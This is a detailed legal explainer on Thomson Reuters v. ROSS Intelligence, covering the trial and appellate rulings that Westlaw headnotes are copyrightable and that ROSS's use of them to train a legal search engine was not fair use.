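# The Third Circuit's ruling on AI training and fair use in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence

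## The dispute, the court decisions and the law they applied

*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* is a United States copyright case about ROSS's use of editorial material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, to train a competing legal search engine. On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled for Thomson Reuters. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote the opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, for a panel that also included Judges L. Felipe Restrepo and Emil Bove. The panel held that copyright covers Westlaw's headnotes, the short statements of single points of law that Westlaw's editors write and place above judicial opinions. It also held that ROSS's use of the headnotes was not fair use, the defence that permits some copying without a licence.

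*3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, from the legal news service Law360, called this the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The case reached an appellate ruling first partly because Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, before AI chatbots that could write were widely known, and partly because the trial judge let ROSS appeal before trial. The judge's February 2025 ruling against ROSS was the first by a US court to reach a conclusion on fair use and AI training data, according to *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block.

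ROSS's product was non-generative AI, which selected passages from existing opinions and wrote nothing of its own. Montgomery-Reeves wrote for the panel that, stripped of ROSS's framing, the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

### Westlaw, Thomson Reuters and ROSS

Thomson Reuters is a media and information company. Its subsidiary West Publishing began as one of the private firms that printed American court decisions when official reporters were scarce, and Westlaw is the online successor to those volumes. Subscribers pay to search judicial opinions, statutes, regulations, journals and treatises. Thomson Reuters claims no copyright in the opinions, which are public, but it does claim copyright in what its editors add. These additions are chiefly the headnotes, of which Westlaw has more than 28 million, and the Key Number System, an index that organizes headnotes and opinions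 by legal topic. Clicking on a headnote takes the user to the passage of the opinion it is based on.

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded ROSS Intelligence after entering an IBM competition to apply its Watson computer to a problem in an industry of their choice. They wanted a lawyer to be able to type a question in plain English, without keywords or search operators, and get back the passages of case law that answered it. ROSS needed examples to teach a program which passages answer which questions. It asked for a licence to use Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor. ROSS then bought about 25,000 training documents, called bulk memos, from the legal research company LegalEase Solutions, whose drafters had used Westlaw headnotes to frame many of the questions. When Thomson Reuters found out, it sued. ROSS shut down during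 the litigation, and LawNext's *The Questions Here Are Hard* (May 2025) describes it as "now-shuttered".

### What each side had to prove

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to reproduce, adapt and distribute a work, and to perform or display it in public. It protects the author's expression but leaves the underlying ideas and facts free for everyone to use. Judicial opinions are also free to use under the Supreme Court's decision in *Banks v. Manchester* (1888). To be protected, a work must be original. Under the governing case, *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), this means that the author created it independently and with at least a little creativity, regardless of how much work it took. The Supreme Court in *Feist* refused protection to the alphabetical listings in a telephone directory.

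A plaintiff in an infringement suit must show that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected parts of the work. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Bibas, 2025), the trial judge's second major opinion in the case, divides copying into two requirements: the defendant must actually have used the work, and the result must be substantially similar to what copyright protects in it. Registering a copyright in time creates a presumption that it is valid, which the defendant may try to rebut.

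These elements are harder to apply here than in most copyright suits because they require comparing three texts: the opinion, the headnote and the question in the bulk memo. A question may resemble a headnote because the drafter copied the headnote or because both follow the judge's wording. In the second case, the drafter has taken nothing that belongs to Thomson Reuters.

A defendant who did copy can still win by showing fair use. Section 107 of the Copyright Act tells courts to consider at least four factors:

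1. The purpose and character of the use. Courts ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is transformative, that is, whether it has a purpose or character different from the original's.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. A novel gets more protection than a factual reference work.
3. The amount and substantiality of the portion used, in relation to the whole work. A small portion can still weigh against the copier if it is the heart of the work.
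4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value. The main concern is that customers will take the copy in place of the original, and courts also look at markets the owner has not yet entered but might in the ordinary course.

Courts weigh the four factors together, without a formula, and usually give most weight to the first and fourth. Fair use is an affirmative defence, so ROSS had the burden of proof. This matters most on the fourth factor, where both sides may have little hard evidence about markets, and the party with the burden loses if the record contains none.

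A judge may grant summary judgment, which is a decision without trial, only when no material fact is genuinely in dispute. This means that no reasonable jury could find for the other side on any fact that could change the outcome. The judge must read the evidence in favour of the party resisting the motion. Fair use complicates the test because it mixes fact and law. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court excused Google's copying of programming-interface code from the Java platform and described the ultimate fair-use question in that case as mostly legal, with some underlying factual questions. Stephanos Bibas, the trial judge in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, thought the factual questions were still in dispute in 2023 and sent the case to a jury, but in 2025 he concluded that they were settled and decided it himself.

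### The trial judge changes his mind

Bibas, a Third Circuit judge, was sitting temporarily in the federal trial court in Delaware. In September 2023, he largely denied both sides' motions for summary judgment in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Bibas, 2023). He found that some copying had occurred, but thought nearly everything else depended on facts that only a jury could decide.

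On originality, he reasoned in 2023 that the strength of the copyright depended on how far each headnote departed from the opinion beneath it. A headnote would be protected only if it varied the judge's words more than trivially. The parties had submitted conflicting evidence about how Westlaw's editors worked, with ROSS citing instructions to follow the court's language closely, so he left the question to a jury.

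Fair use depended mainly on what ROSS's software had done with the headnotes, which was still unclear. ROSS relied on cases about intermediate copying, in which a company copies a work while making a product but the product does not contain the copied expression. Two of them, from the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, concerned video games. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a game maker copied Sega's code to learn how to make cartridges that would run on Sega's console. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), a company copied Sony's code to build software that let people play PlayStation games on a computer. The court found fair use in both cases. Bibas wrote that ROSS's training would fit these cases if its AI only studied language patterns to find quotations from opinions, but not if ROSS had used the headnotes to get its AI to reproduce the editors' creative drafting. The effect on the market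 was also unresolved. A jury might find that ROSS had built a new kind of research platform rather than a substitute for Westlaw, and the parties disagreed about whether Thomson Reuters would ever sell its headnotes as training data.

While preparing for a trial due in August 2024, Bibas reviewed the material again and concluded that his ruling "had not gone far enough". He postponed the trial and invited the parties to argue summary judgment again. The resulting opinion, which opens with the remark that "a wise man knows when he is wrong", is dated February 11, 2025.

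On originality, he now thought he had been wrong to treat the overlap between headnote and opinion as decisive. He reasoned that an editor who chooses which sentences of a long opinion state its important points makes a creative choice, as a sculptor does in deciding what to cut from a block of marble, even if every word kept comes from the opinion. He also found the Key Number System original because Westlaw had chosen one of many logical ways to arrange legal topics.

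On the first fair-use factor, Bibas decided that he had misread the intermediate-copying cases. Those cases concerned computer code, and the courts relied on the fact that the copiers had no other way to reach the unprotected ideas in it. ROSS did not need to copy for that reason, because anyone can read a judicial opinion. Bibas then applied *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that licensing Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine served substantially the same purpose as the photograph Warhol had worked from. Bibas compared purposes at the same broad level. He found that ROSS's use was not transformative, because ROSS had taken material from a legal research tool to build a competing one for profit.

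On the fourth factor, he no longer thought a jury might see ROSS's product as something other than a substitute for Westlaw, because ROSS had meant to compete with it. He also no longer considered it relevant whether Thomson Reuters had ever trained AI on its own headnotes, because an effect on a potential market for training data was enough and ROSS had not shown that there was no such market. He found that the second and third factors favoured ROSS, since headnotes are not especially creative and ROSS never showed them to its users, but that the first and fourth outweighed them. He also rejected several smaller defences, including merger, the rule that wording is unprotected when an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways.

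Very little of this change came from new law. The Supreme Court decided *Warhol* four months before the 2023 opinion, in which Bibas discussed it and declined to "overread one decision". He later acknowledged that his two opinions considered the same precedents and reached different results. He had changed his mind about which precedents fitted and how much he could decide himself. In 2023 he left most of the disputed headnotes to the jury. In 2025 he compared 2,830 of them one by one with the matching questions and opinions, and granted summary judgment on the 2,243 for which he thought no reasonable jury could doubt the copying.

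ROSS Intelligence (2025) complained in its petition to the Third Circuit that the judge had first held that originality and fair use were for the jury to decide and then "reversed course days before trial".

### An appeal before trial

Ordinarily a party can't appeal until a case ends. Federal law allows an earlier appeal, called an interlocutory appeal, when the trial judge certifies a controlling question of law on which there is substantial ground for disagreement and an early answer would bring the case closer to its end. The appeals court may then take or decline the question. ROSS asked for certification, and on April 4, 2025, Bibas agreed and postponed the trial, which was to start on May 12.

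He explained himself on May 23 in a further opinion under the same title, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2025). He stood by his February ruling, but "the questions here are hard", and the fact that he had answered them both ways was part of his evidence that reasonable judges could disagree. An expensive trial would be pointless if he was wrong on either. He also froze the case while the appeal ran, partly because he thought the cost of a trial might finish ROSS off. He certified two questions:

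- whether the headnotes and the Key Number System are original as a matter of law;
- whether ROSS's alleged use of the headnotes was fair use.

The Third Circuit accepted both questions. By the time the parties had briefed the appeal, the first had narrowed and no longer included the Key Number System. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a docket page on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits, lists it as whether "a short quote or paraphrase of a judicial holding" is copyrightable.

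### The argument of June 11, 2026

The panel heard the case in Philadelphia. Mark Davies, for ROSS, opened by arguing that a decision issued two months earlier by another panel of the same court settled the appeal in ROSS's favour. Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026) reported that the earlier panel thought an online platform was likely to succeed in a fair-use defence for copying privately written building codes. After a few sentences, Judge Restrepo steered Davies to the fourth fair-use factor, and the judges rarely let him move off the subject of competition for long.

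The official transcript, the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026), shows Judge Bove asking several times how using ROSS's product differed from logging into Westlaw. Davies talked instead about how the software worked internally. "There's a lot of dancing going on right now," Bove told him. Pressed again, Davies said that the two were "at some level" the same for a user trying to find a case, though ROSS answered with quotations and could not hallucinate. He also agreed that ROSS was a direct competitor, and argued that copyright law should welcome competition. Those answers hurt ROSS's case under *Warhol*, which compares the purposes of the two uses, but it is hard to see what else he could have said, because the record contained ROSS's own advertisements inviting lawyers to choose between the two products.

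Judge Montgomery-Reeves asked most of the questions about originality. She set aside the headnotes that only quote an opinion and asked why the others, which condense a paragraph or more into a few lines, didn't meet a bar that "doesn't seem very high". She also asked whether ROSS could have drawn its questions from the opinions themselves, and Davies said it could have. Bove turned to an example in ROSS's own brief that was meant to show near-verbatim copying. He pointed to its ellipses as a sign that someone at Westlaw had decided what to leave out.

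Montgomery-Reeves then asked what should happen if the first and fourth factors favored Thomson Reuters and the second and third favored ROSS. Davies said ROSS should win. Dale Cendali, for Thomson Reuters, said she knew of no case in which a defendant had won on fair use with that split.

Bove told Cendali that the rivalry between the two companies seemed "a little disconnected from the use", since customers never saw a headnote in ROSS's results, and he asked which market the fourth factor was about. She named three kinds of harm: lost Westlaw customers, the loss of Thomson Reuters's exclusive use of its headnotes to train its own tools, and damage to a potential market for licences to train AI. When Restrepo asked for her best evidence of any harm, she cited ROSS's advertising and its admission that some customers had switched. Bove also raised the possibility that a headnote works like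 the interface code in *Google v. Oracle*, by pointing the user to the public text that holds the real content. Cendali answered that *Google* had depended on letting programmers use their existing skills on a new platform, and that nothing similar was at stake here.

During rebuttal, Montgomery-Reeves had Davies confirm that ROSS's system was not generative AI and would not write a brief or give advice in its own words. Bove returned to *Sega*. He said that nobody can read a console's machine code without copying and decoding it, whereas ROSS's employees could read judicial opinions. He rejected the suggestion that the two situations were alike, saying, "I just don't think it is." *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026), a report published the same day by the regulatory news service MLex, suggested that the judges' focus could signal willingness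 to address the AI-training question rather than dispose of the case on narrower grounds.

### The affirmance, and what is left for Delaware

The panel affirmed the partial summary judgment, holding that the undisputed evidence was enough to decide both questions without a jury. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the headnotes "possess a creative spark" and that ROSS had "aspired to be a direct competitor" while using them for a highly similar purpose. ROSS had simplified the appeal by not contesting there that LegalEase and a subcontractor had copied headnotes, or that their acts could be legally attributed to ROSS.

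The panel did not rule on whether the Key Number System is original. Bibas had certified that question for appeal along with the originality of the headnotes, but ROSS never argued it in its briefs, so the panel treated it as forfeited, meaning ROSS could no longer raise it. The trial judge's finding that the system is original therefore still stands between these parties, though the panel did not review it. Whether ROSS copied the system is a separate question for trial. LegalEase had sent ROSS a list of 91 Westlaw topics, which ROSS admits it "considered" in drawing up 38 topics of its own for an experiment it later abandoned.

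Unless the full Third Circuit or a higher court changes the result, the district court in Delaware still has other issues to resolve. A jury may have to decide whether the copyrights in some of the 2,243 headnotes have expired. Thomson Reuters also accuses ROSS of infringing many thousands of other headnotes, and for those Thomson Reuters must still prove copying and similarity. It also complains about 500 opinions that LegalEase delivered with Westlaw's annotations attached, which ROSS says it did nothing with.

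Thomson Reuters also argues that ROSS is liable for LegalEase's infringement, both because ROSS knowingly contributed to it and because ROSS had the power to supervise LegalEase and profited from its conduct. In 2023 Bibas found the evidence on both theories too contested for summary judgment, and he left those rulings unchanged in his 2025 opinion.

The last claim is for tortious interference. Thomson Reuters says that ROSS induced LegalEase to break the terms of its Westlaw subscription. Bibas threw out the part based on a ban on using Westlaw to build a competing product, because federal copyright law displaces state claims that cover the same copying. The parts about running a scraping bot and sharing passwords survived. A jury would have to decide what ROSS knew about LegalEase's contract, whether it intentionally caused a breach and whether it had any justification. Damages are also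 undecided. Shortly before the ruling, Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* described ROSS, which would have to pay any damages, as a "defunct legal tech startup".

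## How ROSS built its search engine and what it copied

In 2014, Andrew Arruda, Jimoh Ovbiagele and Pargles Dall'Oglio came second in an IBM student competition with a legal research project, and they founded ROSS Intelligence to develop it. The most detailed public account of what they built is *Redacted Page Proof Brief for Appellant*, the company's opening brief in the Third Circuit. The brief gives ROSS's side, and Thomson Reuters's answer concentrated on where the training material came from rather than on the software.

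ROSS stopped using Watson and built a search engine that worked in two stages. It had bought about ten million judicial opinions to search. When a lawyer typed a question in plain English, an ordinary keyword search first picked out passages from the opinions that might be relevant. A second program then scored each passage against the question and sorted them from best to worst. The lawyer saw this list of quotations, with no headnotes or commentary.

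ROSS used a second stage because keyword search ignores how words relate to each other. ROSS gave the example of "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog," which contain the same words but mean different things. Likewise, a lawyer who uses keyword search to find out when a tenant can sue a landlord will also get passages about landlords suing tenants. ROSS needed training material to train the second program to distinguish between the two.

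### Training on graded examples

ROSS used supervised learning, in which a program learns a task from examples that people have labelled, so nobody at the company wrote rules for what makes a passage a good answer. To build a spam filter this way, for example, developers collect emails, label each one as spam or not, and let the program adjust itself until its guesses match the labels. The program can then sort emails that nobody has labelled.

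Each of ROSS's examples consisted of a question, a passage from an opinion and a grade for how well the passage answered it. During training, the program ranks the passages, compares its ranking with the human grades and changes its internal settings to reduce errors. Developers usually hold back some examples to check that the program can handle questions it wasn't trained on. ROSS's lawyers told Bibas that the company had used 80% of its material for training and 20% for this kind of check.

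The 25,000 or so bulk memos supplied the examples. Each had one question and four to six passages, so ROSS had between 100,000 and 150,000 graded pairs. Montgomery-Reeves set out the four grades in her opinion for the panel:

- **Great:** the passage answers the question completely.
- **Good:** it mostly answers the question.
- **Topical:** it answers the question only in part.
- **Irrelevant:** it doesn't answer the question.

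Each memo had to include at least one passage of every grade. The question in one memo that ROSS showed the court was, "Is it necessary to establish a fiduciary relationship for a claim of accounting?" (An accounting is a claim used to make someone disclose what they did with money, and a fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to act in another person's interest.) A great passage would state whether the relationship is required. A topical one might describe accounting claims in general and barely mention the relationship.

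ROSS needed the poor answers as much as the good ones. Mark Davies, who argued the appeal for ROSS, told the judges that "you need that wrong answer", according to the Third Circuit's transcript. A program trained only on great passages could give every passage a high score and never be corrected. Topical passages were probably the most useful for training, because they share much of the question's vocabulary without fully answering it, and keyword search is bad at detecting that difference.

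ROSS paid LegalEase $1 million for the memos, or $40 per memo and roughly $7 to $10 per graded passage. The memos totaled about 50,000 pages. A lawyer earning a share of $40 can't spend long thinking up a question and finding six passages of varying quality, so LegalEase had a strong reason to start from someone else's work.

### The refused subscription

ROSS asked for a Westlaw subscription and was refused, according to Thomson Reuters' *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025). Bibas (2023) noted in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that Thomson Reuters does not let customers use Westlaw to develop a competing platform.

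ROSS may then have tried to get the material through other parties. At the oral argument, Judge Bove asked Davies about ROSS's communications with the law firm Dentons and with another party about getting the material "through them". Davies didn't deny the communications, but said they were relevant to the claims about breach of Westlaw's terms, which are still awaiting trial, and not to fair use. There was also evidence that a ROSS executive had posed as an individual practitioner to see Westlaw's terms of use, although ROSS says that much of the evidence about what it knew of those terms dates from well after its dealings with LegalEase.

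The refusal matters little to the copyright claim. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a case about a parody of a pop song, the Supreme Court said that being denied permission does not count against fair use, because a fair use needs no permission. Bibas relied on that passage in 2023 to set aside the charge of bad faith. In 2025 he accepted that a jury might find bad faith, but thought such a finding would not change the result.

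### How LegalEase wrote the memos

LegalEase was a Westlaw customer. It took on the project and passed part of the work to a subcontractor, Morae Global. Their drafters followed written guides, and Thomson Reuters reproduced pages from these in its brief, including one titled "Best Practices Guide for ROSS Intelligence". Combined with the panel's description of the memos, they give a fairly clear picture of the procedure:

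1. The drafter opened a topic in the Key Number System and counted the headnotes under it. One guide used forgery as its example. A single subdivision held 293 headnotes, which meant 293 possible memos.
2. The drafter chose a headnote and turned it into a question. The guide's example was a headnote stating that, under Nevada law, abandonment of property may be inferred from acts done. It became "May abandonment of property under Nevada Law be inferred from acts done".
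3. For the "great" answer, the drafter usually took the passage that Westlaw's editors had linked to the headnote.
4. The drafter added the weaker passages and graded them.

The most useful pair in a memo was a plainly worded legal point and the passage in the opinion that supports it, and Westlaw's editors had therefore often supplied both. The passage is public because it is part of a judicial opinion. The editors' link saved LegalEase the work of finding it, but Bibas wrote in 2023 that the heart of a headnote is its original expression, not its link to the opinion. His later infringement ruling accordingly compares the wording of the questions with that of the headnotes. Thomson Reuters maintains that ROSS also copied the editors' choice of passages and their arrangement by topic.

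ROSS said that the headnotes influenced the questions but that lawyers ultimately drafted them, and LegalEase's guide did tell drafters not to paste headnotes straight in. Davies argued that the answers were the core of a memo. That fairly describes the training, because a question with no graded answers is useless to a ranking program, but it has little bearing on whether the questions copied the headnotes. In the Nevada example, the drafter changed only the order of a few words.

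For a time, LegalEase also used a bot to collect text from Westlaw. Thomson Reuters says the contractors copied about 17,000 annotated cases to obtain the headnotes, and hundreds of thousands over the whole project. Thomson Reuters had already sued LegalEase over similar facts and settled that case two days before suing ROSS, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Tells Appeals Court ROSS's Copying Was Theft, Not Innovation* (2025).

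The parties still disagree about how much ROSS knew. ROSS told the Third Circuit that it had expected the drafters to use any reliable legal database and learned only later where the questions came from. There is evidence that LegalEase was secretive and resisted supervision, but Thomson Reuters has testimony that ROSS dictated how LegalEase worked. A company can infringe copyright without knowing it, so this dispute mainly affects the claims still awaiting trial. Copyright law sometimes reduces damages for an innocent infringer, but Bibas ruled this out because Westlaw's headnotes carry a copyright notice.

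### From memos to a ranking program

ROSS then converted the memos into numbers. It first removed very common words, such as "is" and "of", and reduced the rest to their dictionary forms, so that "swam" and "swimming" both became "swim". For each pair of question and passage, it then calculated 27 values, called features, that described the question, the passage and the relationship between them. A feature might measure how many words the two share or how close they are in meaning. ROSS also converted each pair's grade into a number from 0 to 3.

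ROSS used these rows to train LambdaMART, a freely available ranking program. LambdaMART builds a long series of small decision trees. Each tree checks a few features and moves a passage's score up or down, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The program gives the most weight to errors that most disrupt the ranking, such as an irrelevant passage in first place. When a lawyer typed in a new question, ROSS's software calculated the same features for each passage from the keyword search, and the trees scored the passages.

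ROSS says it used neural language models to capture the meaning of questions, but LambdaMART, which did the ranking, relies on decision trees. Davies described only part of the system when telling the judges that ROSS had used deep-learning neural networks, the technology behind today's AI.

ROSS also maintains that its model did not "capture or retain" the wording of the memos. This is plausible for the ranking program, because decision trees that work on 27 numbers have little room to store sentences. Thomson Reuters replied that ROSS had copied the memos several times to train on them. In 2023, Bibas described this part of the case as uncontested. ROSS kept the memos on its servers, copied them into its machine-learning system, sent another copy to a second server, made more copies on employees' computers and copied parts into another document for labelling. US law treats each of these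 as a reproduction, even if no customer ever sees it. Whether the purpose excuses such copying is a question of fair use.

These copies infringed only if the memos contained protected wording from Westlaw. Bibas wrote that "making a copy of a non-copy is not copyright infringement". Thomson Reuters therefore had to show that the memos' questions came from its headnotes.

### Comparing the question, the headnote and the opinion

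Someone who independently writes the same sentence as another author has not copied it. A plaintiff can prove actual copying directly, for instance with an admission, or indirectly, by showing that the defendant had access to the work and produced something suspiciously similar. LegalEase had access to Westlaw and admitted copying at least portions of the headnotes, so Bibas found in 2023 that some copying had taken place. It was harder to identify which headnotes LegalEase had copied.

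Substantial similarity concerns how much the defendant took. The court ignores whatever copyright does not protect, then asks whether an ordinary user would consider the two works basically the same. The ordinary user of a headnote is a lawyer, so Bibas considered himself well placed to make the comparison.

The real headnotes and questions are under seal, so he invented an example for his 2025 opinion. He took a sentence from the Supreme Court's decision in *Feist*, wrote a headnote for it and turned the headnote into a question. Divided into its parts, the example looks like this:

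| Part | Supreme Court's opinion | Headnote | Memo question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Original, as the term is used in copyright" | "Originality, for copyright purposes" | "originality for copyright purposes" |
| Verb | "means only that" | "means that" | "Does … mean that" |
| First condition | "independently created by the author (as opposed to copied from other works)" | "independently created" | "independently created" |
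| Second condition | "possesses at least some minimal degree of creativity" | "has some minimal degree of creativity" | "has some minimal degree of creativity" |

The question departs from the Court's wording everywhere the headnote does, and in the same way. A drafter working from the opinion alone might also have shortened the sentence, but would be unlikely to have changed "original" to "originality" and "possesses" to "has", and dropped "only", "at least" and the words in brackets. The natural explanation is that the drafter was looking at the headnote, and that is enough to infer actual copying. If the question had kept "possesses" and the bracketed words, the evidence would have suggested that the drafter used the opinion.

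Infringement also requires substantial similarity. Phrases such as "independently created" and "minimal degree of creativity" come from the Supreme Court, and anyone may use them, so Westlaw can claim only the editor's choices about what to cut and how to rephrase the rest. ROSS argued that when a work contains so little protected material, a copy should infringe only if it is virtually identical, which is the Ninth Circuit's test for works with "thin" copyright. Bibas did not adopt that test by name, but he accepted its reasoning and required a closer match where there was less to protect. In his example, the question meets even a strict standard because it repeats almost the whole headnote. Little of the headnote is left without the Court's own words, which is why ROSS disputed its originality.

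### From 25,000 questions to 2,243 headnotes

ROSS's own expert, Barbara Frederiksen-Cross, produced the evidence that narrowed the case. She matched each memo question with the most similar headnote, and each of those headnotes with the most similar passage in the opinion. She then rated the similarity of each pair from one to five. A question was damaging to ROSS if it closely matched a headnote that did not closely match the opinion. She found 3,384 such questions. The parties disagree about whether copyright still covers 554 of the headnotes involved, which leaves 2,830.

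ROSS divided the 2,830 into three groups, and Bibas ruled on each in 2023:

- Thomson Reuters had left 1,623 off its list of copied headnotes, so he excluded them from its motion.
- ROSS offered evidence on 1,019 that the headnote was identical to the opinion, or that the question was closer to the opinion than to the headnote. This sat awkwardly with its own expert's ratings, but he thought that a jury could accept it.
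- ROSS raised no specific objection to the other 188, and he found those substantially similar to the questions. A jury still had to decide whether they were original.

Judge Bibas changed his approach in 2025. He let the 1,623 headnotes back in because ROSS had filed its expert's report on the same day that Thomson Reuters filed its list, so Thomson Reuters had no chance to use the report. He treated the expert's ratings as a concession that the drafters had copied the headnotes, but checked the texts himself. He ruled for Thomson Reuters on the 2,243 headnotes whose wording closely tracked the question but not the underlying judicial opinion. His ruling refers in some places to 3,384 headnotes and in others to 2,830, but Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the 2,243 came from the batch of 2,830. By that count, he accepted about four in five.

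Thomson Reuters could prove without a trial that 2,243 headnotes were copied, but LegalEase probably used many more. When a headnote repeats an opinion word for word, comparing the texts can't show which of the two a question was based on. The method therefore favoured headnotes in which Westlaw's editors had reworded the opinion. This also helped Thomson Reuters on appeal, because those headnotes have the best claim to be original.

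ROSS did not contest the copying on appeal, so the panel could take it as given, although Montgomery-Reeves told Davies at the argument that she had "looked at a lot of" the headnotes. ROSS gave up little by not contesting it, because neither certified question was about copying and LegalEase's admission would have made it difficult to deny.

### The headnotes still awaiting trial

Thomson Reuters accuses ROSS of infringing 21,787 headnotes in all, so more than 19,000 remain undecided. Bibas refused to clear ROSS of infringing any of them because he wasn't confident that a jury would have to side with ROSS on even one.

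Thomson Reuters had asked Bibas to rule in its favour on a further 5,367 headnotes. He had earlier ordered ROSS to list every headnote that quoted an opinion verbatim or nearly so, and ROSS had left these off the list. Thomson Reuters argued that ROSS had thereby admitted they were protectable. Bibas replied that ROSS might have conceded that the headnotes differed from the opinions, but not that the memo questions had copied the headnotes. He left all 5,367 for trial, along with those of the 2,830 headnotes for which he thought the comparison was less clear.

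Davies told the panel that ROSS had copied only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, a figure ROSS used repeatedly on appeal. That comes to about 22,400 headnotes, close to the number Thomson Reuters accuses ROSS of infringing. The 2,243 headnotes covered by the ruling are about 0.008% of the total.

### ROSS closes

When a court first ruled on any of this, ROSS had been out of business for more than two years. The founders announced the closure on December 11, 2020, seven months after Thomson Reuters sued. ROSS Intelligence's *Announcement* (2020) told customers that the platform would stop working on January 31, 2021, and offered to help them move to Fastcase, vLex or Casetext, three other legal research services. The founders wrote that the lawsuit had made it impossible to raise more money and that their funds were running out. They said insurance would cover the litigation costs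 and the company would continue to exist so it could fight the suit.

ROSS gave a slightly different explanation in its 2025 appeal brief, saying that the lawsuit had forced it to close "to pay its lawyer fees". That is hard to reconcile with the founders' original explanation if insurance was covering those fees. The original explanation, that investors would not fund a company in the middle of such a lawsuit, is more convincing. Thomson Reuters denies that the lawsuit caused the closure. It cites testimony from ROSS's executives and an investor, but the testimony is redacted in the public version of its brief.

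ROSS Intelligence also pointed out to the Third Circuit that Thomson Reuters later bought Casetext, which ROSS called its main competitor, for $650 million.

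## Whether a headnote is original enough for copyright

ROSS did not contest the copying on appeal, so apart from fair use, it could argue only that the copied wording was not original. Because headnotes often stay close to the judge's own words, the parties disputed how much an editor must contribute before copyright protects the result.

### What *Feist* requires

In 1991, the Supreme Court held that Feist Publications had not infringed copyright by copying listings from Rural Telephone Service's customer directory, because the listings were not original. Rural, a small Kansas company, had refused to license them to Feist, which made directories for larger areas. Feist copied them anyway, including a few fictitious entries that Rural had planted. ROSS was also refused a licence, and Thomson Reuters could also prove the copying that followed.

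The Court defined an original work as one that its author created independently, rather than copied from another work, and that has "at least some minimal degree of creativity". It called the required level of creativity extremely low and said that most works reach it easily, however crude or obvious they are.

Effort does not make a work original. Some lower courts had protected directories to reward the labour of compiling them, under the "sweat of the brow" doctrine, but the Court rejected that approach. Thomson Reuters therefore gains nothing from the size of Westlaw or the cost of employing lawyers to annotate it. Copyright, unlike a patent, does not require novelty. The Court explained that if two poets independently write the same poem, neither poem is new but both are original. Bibas relied on the distinction between novelty and originality when he found the Key Number System original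 even if any first-year law student would recognize its categories.

An accurate headnote can qualify for copyright, but accuracy alone is not enough. Nobody can own a fact, but the Court said that a writer who states facts in original words may be able to stop others from copying those words. The same applies to rules of law. Anyone may say that Nevada courts can infer abandonment of property from a person's acts, and Westlaw can at most own its particular wording of that rule.

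The standard excludes some works. Rural had listed its subscribers' names, towns and telephone numbers in alphabetical order. State regulation required it to publish the listings, and the Court considered alphabetical order "practically inevitable", so Rural had made no choice that could show creativity. Whether a headnote is different depends on the choices its editor can make.

### What Westlaw's editors decide

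The panel drew on Thomson Reuters's guidelines for writing headnotes. Editors pick out the "most important points" in an opinion and include only the facts essential to each. They keep a headnote to 800 characters where possible, or roughly 130 words. They generally follow the court's language, but Montgomery-Reeves also quoted the requirement that a headnote "make sense to a reader who doesn't have the opinion".

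The argument for originality runs as follows:

1. An opinion does not come divided into points of law. The editor decides which passages state a point worth a headnote, and how many headnotes the opinion needs.
2. For each point, the editor decides how much of the facts and reasoning a reader needs.
3. The editor then finds words that state the point briefly and correctly.
4. The guidelines limit these decisions without settling them, so two competent editors could both follow the guidelines and write different headnotes.
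5. *Feist* requires only a little creativity, and decisions of this kind supply it.

Thomson Reuters's appeal brief also listed the choices of which passage of the opinion to link to a headnote and where to file the headnote in the Key Number System, according to Briefly's *Thomson Reuters Tells Appeals Court*. These choices shape the database, but they do little to show that the wording of a particular headnote is original.

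The fourth step is the most open to challenge, and the best evidence for it is that a headnote must stand alone. Suppose a judge discusses a lease for two pages and concludes, "That notice was not enough." To turn that sentence into a headnote, an editor has to explain who gave the notice, what kind it was and what it failed to do. One editor might write about tenants in general, and another might confine the point to commercial tenants who gave notice by email. Both versions could be accurate. Lawyers constantly argue about how broadly to read a decision, so choosing between the versions takes judgment. But part of that judgment concerns what the law is, which nobody can own, so the judgment helps Thomson Reuters only to the extent that it shows in the headnote's wording.

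The panel accepted a very similar argument. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial work* (2026) reports that, in the panel's view, editors had to decide which legal issue each headnote would cover, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to describe the point accurately and concisely. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that each headnote had to "stand on its own without reference to the opinion" while reflecting the passage accurately. She concluded that these decisions showed "the requisite minimal 'creative spark'".

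This reasoning also helps explain why the panel saw no need for a jury. If originality comes from the decisions the job requires, the conflicting evidence that troubled Bibas in 2023 matters much less, because the guidelines themselves show that editors have decisions to make.

### The sculptor and the block of marble

Bibas had reached the same result in 2025 through different reasoning. He first treated the headnotes together as a compilation, a work made by selecting and arranging existing material. Under *Feist*, a compilation can be original even if nobody can own any single item in it. Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying* reports that Thomson Reuters made a related point on appeal, noting that the Copyright Office recognizes Westlaw's "original selection and arrangement" and registers the material.

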